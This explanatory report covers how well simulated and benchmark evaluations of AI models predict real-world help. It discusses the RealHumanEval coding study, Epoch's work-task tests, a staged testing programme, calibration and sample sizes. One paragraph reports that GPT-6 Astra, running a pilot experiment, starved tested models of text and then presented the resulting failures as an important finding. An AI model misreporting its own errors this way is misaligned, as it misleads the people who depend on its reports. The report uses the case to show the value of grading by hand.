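Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. It is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With $n$ methods and rank differences $d$, it is

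$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

A correlation of 0.8 across only five methods is weak evidence that the gridworld has predictive value. Five methods can finish in 120 different orders, and 8 of those match the gridworld order at least this well, so a gridworld with no predictive value would produce a correlation of 0.8 or more about 7% of the time. A common approximation, which is rough for so few methods, gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99. With the same correlation, researchers would need about 16 methods to raise the interval's lower bound to 0.5.

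Few groups have the resources to test 16 methods on people, but researchers can combine results from smaller studies. If ten independent studies each compared two methods in both simulation and real use, and the better method was the same in nine of them, that much agreement would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. This works only if researchers also publish the studies in which the order changed.

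Such a collection could include the three assistants that Suh and colleagues tested on WildBench and with people. The assistants ranked in the same order in both tests, but three methods would do that by chance one time in six, and people could hardly tell the bottom two apart.

### Coding benchmarks and programmers' time

Programming is one of the few areas where benchmark results have been compared directly with the help people get. HumanEval is a benchmark of short programming problems that a language model solves by itself. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that do better on such benchmarks also make programmers faster. The 243 participants, most of them computer science students, had 35 minutes to finish as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked alone, while others had a model that either suggested code as they typed or answered questions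 in a chat window. The models couldn't see the task descriptions, so, as in an assistance game, only the person knew the goal at the start.

People working alone took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table shows how much time each model saved.

| Model | Rank on coding benchmarks | Seconds saved per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 78 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 3 | 64 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 4 | −10 |

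The rank correlation is 0.4, and it falls to −0.5 without CodeLlama-7b. We can't learn much about coding benchmarks from either figure, because the savings of the top three models are too close to separate. GPT-4o's position is also uncertain, because Mozannar and colleagues added it later, without random assignment, and tested it only in chat. But the drop shows how a single weak method can make a benchmark look predictive. Adding a helper that acts at random will usually raise the correlation, because almost any test ranks that helper last.

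The time people saved was not proportional to the gain in benchmark score. In chat, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-7b, and people finished tasks 22.8% faster with it. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people were only 8.3% faster with it. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that beyond some point, a higher benchmark score may bring little practical benefit.

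The study was too small to establish whether that is true. The 95% confidence interval for the 8.3% runs from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster, so the second improvement could have been as large as the first. Task times had a standard deviation of 153 seconds, so detecting a difference of 30 seconds (about 8% of the average time) would require roughly 400 people in each group. The groups that had a model contained 25 to 35 people each.

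The effect of help from the models also varied with the kind of task. With that help, people took 26.3% less time to rearrange data and 17.1% less time to edit existing code, but 11.4% longer on algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval itself. These differences are only suggestive. If they are real, the models helped least on the benchmark's own problems, perhaps because a model can solve such a problem from its full description, but the programmer still has to provide that description.

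People's preferences were a worse guide to productivity than the benchmarks were. Programmers accepted 9% of the code suggestions from CodeLlama-7b and 5% of those from CodeLlama-34b, though only the larger model saved them time. They also rated the larger model as less helpful. Some complained that its suggestions ignored the rest of their code, and its chat replies took about 10 seconds, twice as long as other models' replies. A more useful sign was whether accepted code was still in the program up to a minute later, and the larger model did better on that measure.

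### Equal on an index, 17 points apart at work

Benchmarks can also fail to separate models that perform differently at work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. It also tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a model's score is the share of the requirements for a human employee that its work meets. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

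In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also have equal scores on the index (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November results in which GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. A company choosing between them by the index would have had no reason to prefer either.

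Part of the explanation may be that an overall index hides differences between fields by averaging them. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering. A developer can reduce this problem by using scores from the field closest to the product's work.

Chance may also explain part of the gap. The October test had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a gap of 17 points could come from two tasks on which one model met nearly every requirement and the other met almost none. The models also worked alone from instructions, so the comparison is evidence about benchmarks in general, not about goal inference.

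Grading by hand can catch mistakes that an automatic check would miss. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the tested models too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic check for a finished report with results would have passed this work.

An AI agent can also meet most of a project's requirements and still produce work that nobody would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of real freelance projects on which human judges considered an AI agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent reached 15.8%, up from 2.5% when the benchmark came out. These percentages aren't comparable with Epoch's because the tasks differ. A customer who needs a finished product cares about the share of acceptable projects,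 but someone who only wants a first draft may be happy with work that meets two thirds of the requirements.

### A programme in five stages

A developer could test whether a method carries over to a product by changing one condition at a time and deciding in advance which result would count against the method. The tests below start with an assistant that works well in a simulated kitchen with eight recipes.

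| Stage | Main measures | Result that would count against the method |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the list from 8 goals to 64 and then 512, and change nothing else | Steps saved and wrong offers per task | It saves no more steps than a helper that treats all goals as equally likely |
| Give the simulated user an unlisted goal in three tasks out of ten | Wrong actions, and confidence when the goal is missing | The user takes longer than without help, or the assistant is as confident about missing goals as about listed ones |
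| Switch to simulated users the method has never practised with | Lead over the best alternative with each simulator | The lead disappears with a simulator based on real people's behaviour |
| Let people bring their own goals | Time to a result they accept, including time spent refusing and repairing | People do no better than with the best alternative, or unwanted actions cost more time than wanted ones save |
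| Assign users at random to the method or an alternative for several weeks | Tasks finished, actions undone, and users who switch it off | The lead disappears once the novelty has worn off, or serious errors are more common |

The alternatives should include a strong language model that gets the same information, tools and computing budget but has no separate step for listing goals or estimating their probabilities. If the language model does as well as the assistant, explicit goal inference has added nothing, though the assistant may still be a good product. The developer should put equal effort into tuning both and use a current language model, because beating a two-year-old one is weak evidence that the assistant is better than what a customer could buy instead.

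**More goals.** The entropy bound is a rough benchmark for the first stage. It limits wrong offers to 3 for eight equally likely goals, 6 for 64 and 9 for 512. If wrong offers rise much faster than this, the longer list of goals alone doesn't explain the increase, and the developer should check the human model and the approximations in the inference. The new recipes should share ingredients about as often as the old ones. Otherwise the test changes how easy the goals are to tell apart as well as how many there are.

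**Missing goals and calibration.** An assistant is calibrated if its guesses come true as often as its stated probabilities imply. Suppose it makes 60 guesses with 90% confidence and 45 are right, and another 40 with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The usual summary takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group and weights it by the group's size:

$$0.6 \times |0.90 - 0.75| + 0.4 \times |0.60 - 0.60| = 0.09$$

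Even with an average calibration error of only 9 points, an assistant's confident offers may save no time. If a wanted offer saves 10 seconds and an unwanted one wastes 30, the assistant's probabilities imply that each confident offer saves 6 seconds on average, but the actual average is zero. The developer should therefore report calibration near the probability at which the assistant acts, and do so separately for listed and missing goals, because a good average over all tasks can hide complete confidence in the wrong goal whenever the right one is missing.

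**Unseen simulators.** Suh and colleagues ran a test of this kind. The table compares two assistants, one trained with a role-playing language model and the other with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages. Judges scored each from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The role-player | 88.5 | 88.7 |
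| The fine-tuned simulator | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| A fine-tuned simulator that neither had met | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistants seem equally good in the first row. In the last row, the gap is almost ten points, and people also preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. The developers of the unseen simulator had trained it on conversations from a different period and with different chatbots, so it provided a substantially different test. Only comparisons within a row are fair, because a cooperative simulated user raises every assistant's score. Conversations should also be long enough for problems to build up. Suh and colleagues compared the second assistant with one trained with a role-player that used real opening messages. The gap between them grew with each exchange when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but stayed roughly constant when the role-player did.

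Before relying on a simulator, the developer can compare the assistant's success rate with simulated users to its success rate with a small group of real ones. Zhou and colleagues did this at five levels of difficulty. Using the same weighted average as in the calibration example, the gap was 9.6 percentage points when GPT-4o simulated the users and 17.2 when GPT-5.1 did. Different groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points, so it isn't reasonable to expect a much smaller gap from a simulator. GPT-4o came close to that figure even though it didn't write like people do, so a realistic success rate doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour.

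**People with their own goals.** Moving from simulated users to people with their own goals changes both who the assistant helps and where the goals come from. The developer can separate these effects by recruiting participants in pairs. One person brings a task they want done and writes down the goal before starting, and the other receives that description as an assignment. Both have the same goal, so if the assistant helps only the second person, the likely cause is that people treat their own goals differently from assigned ones. The Minecraft building study could not make this comparison because its participants worked from an assigned blueprint.

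Participants should be able to revise their written goal and say why. Scoring shouldn't penalize an assistant for missing the original goal if it changed the person's mind for the better, or reward it for persuading people to accept something easier. The records should also separate requested from unrequested help. Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers were 3 to 10 times as likely to accept a code suggestion they had requested as one they hadn't, so a single acceptance rate depends heavily on how often people ask.

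In the weeks-long field experiment, the developer should assign each person to one assistant rather than alternate assistants between tasks, because habits learned with one would affect work with the other. Colleagues who share documents should get the same assistant for the same reason. The developer should keep the underlying language model fixed during the trial or change it for all groups at once. Users who switch the assistant off should still be counted in their original group. Otherwise, an assistant that annoys many users could look good because those who stopped using it would be missing from the results.

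To find out whether results in the simulated kitchen predict results in the product, a researcher must test several methods with real users, including some that did badly in the kitchen. If only the best method in the kitchen reaches real users, the researcher can't learn whether the others would have helped them more.

### How many people the tests need

Suppose each participant compares two assistants once and picks the better one. If there is no difference, each assistant should win 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 58%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a researcher needs about

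$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(0.58 - 0.50)^2} \approx 306$$

independent comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and 0.25 is the variance of a choice between two equally good options. A study with 100 comparisons would detect the difference only about 36% of the time. Halving the difference, to a win rate of 54%, quadruples the requirement to 1,225.

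Researchers often collect several choices from each person. These choices are not independent, because someone who likes short answers will tend to favour the same assistant every time. With $m$ choices per person and a correlation of $r$ between them, a test needs $1 + (m-1)r$ times as many choices as it would if they were independent. The table shows the effect for five choices per person.

| Correlation between one person's choices | Choices needed | People needed |
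|---|---|---|
| 0 | 306 | 62 |
| 0.2 | 551 | 111 |
| 0.5 | 918 | 184 |

Suh and colleagues collected at least 450 choices for each pair of assistants, from at least 90 people. To account for repeated choices, they treated each conversation as a unit when estimating uncertainty. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator had a win rate of 58% (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%), so its advantage is probably real but could be anywhere from about half to one and a half times as large.

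A field experiment usually needs more people, because each person uses only one assistant. To detect a rise in the share of tasks finished from 60% to 65%, a developer would need about 1,470 people in each group if everyone did one task. Having each person do several tasks would reduce that number, though less than proportionally.

Rare errors require the largest trials. If an assistant completes $n$ independent tasks without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. It therefore takes about 3,000 error-free tasks to show that fewer than one task in a thousand ends in a serious error. An assistant that completed 306 tasks without deleting a file it should have kept could still make that mistake in about one task in a hundred.
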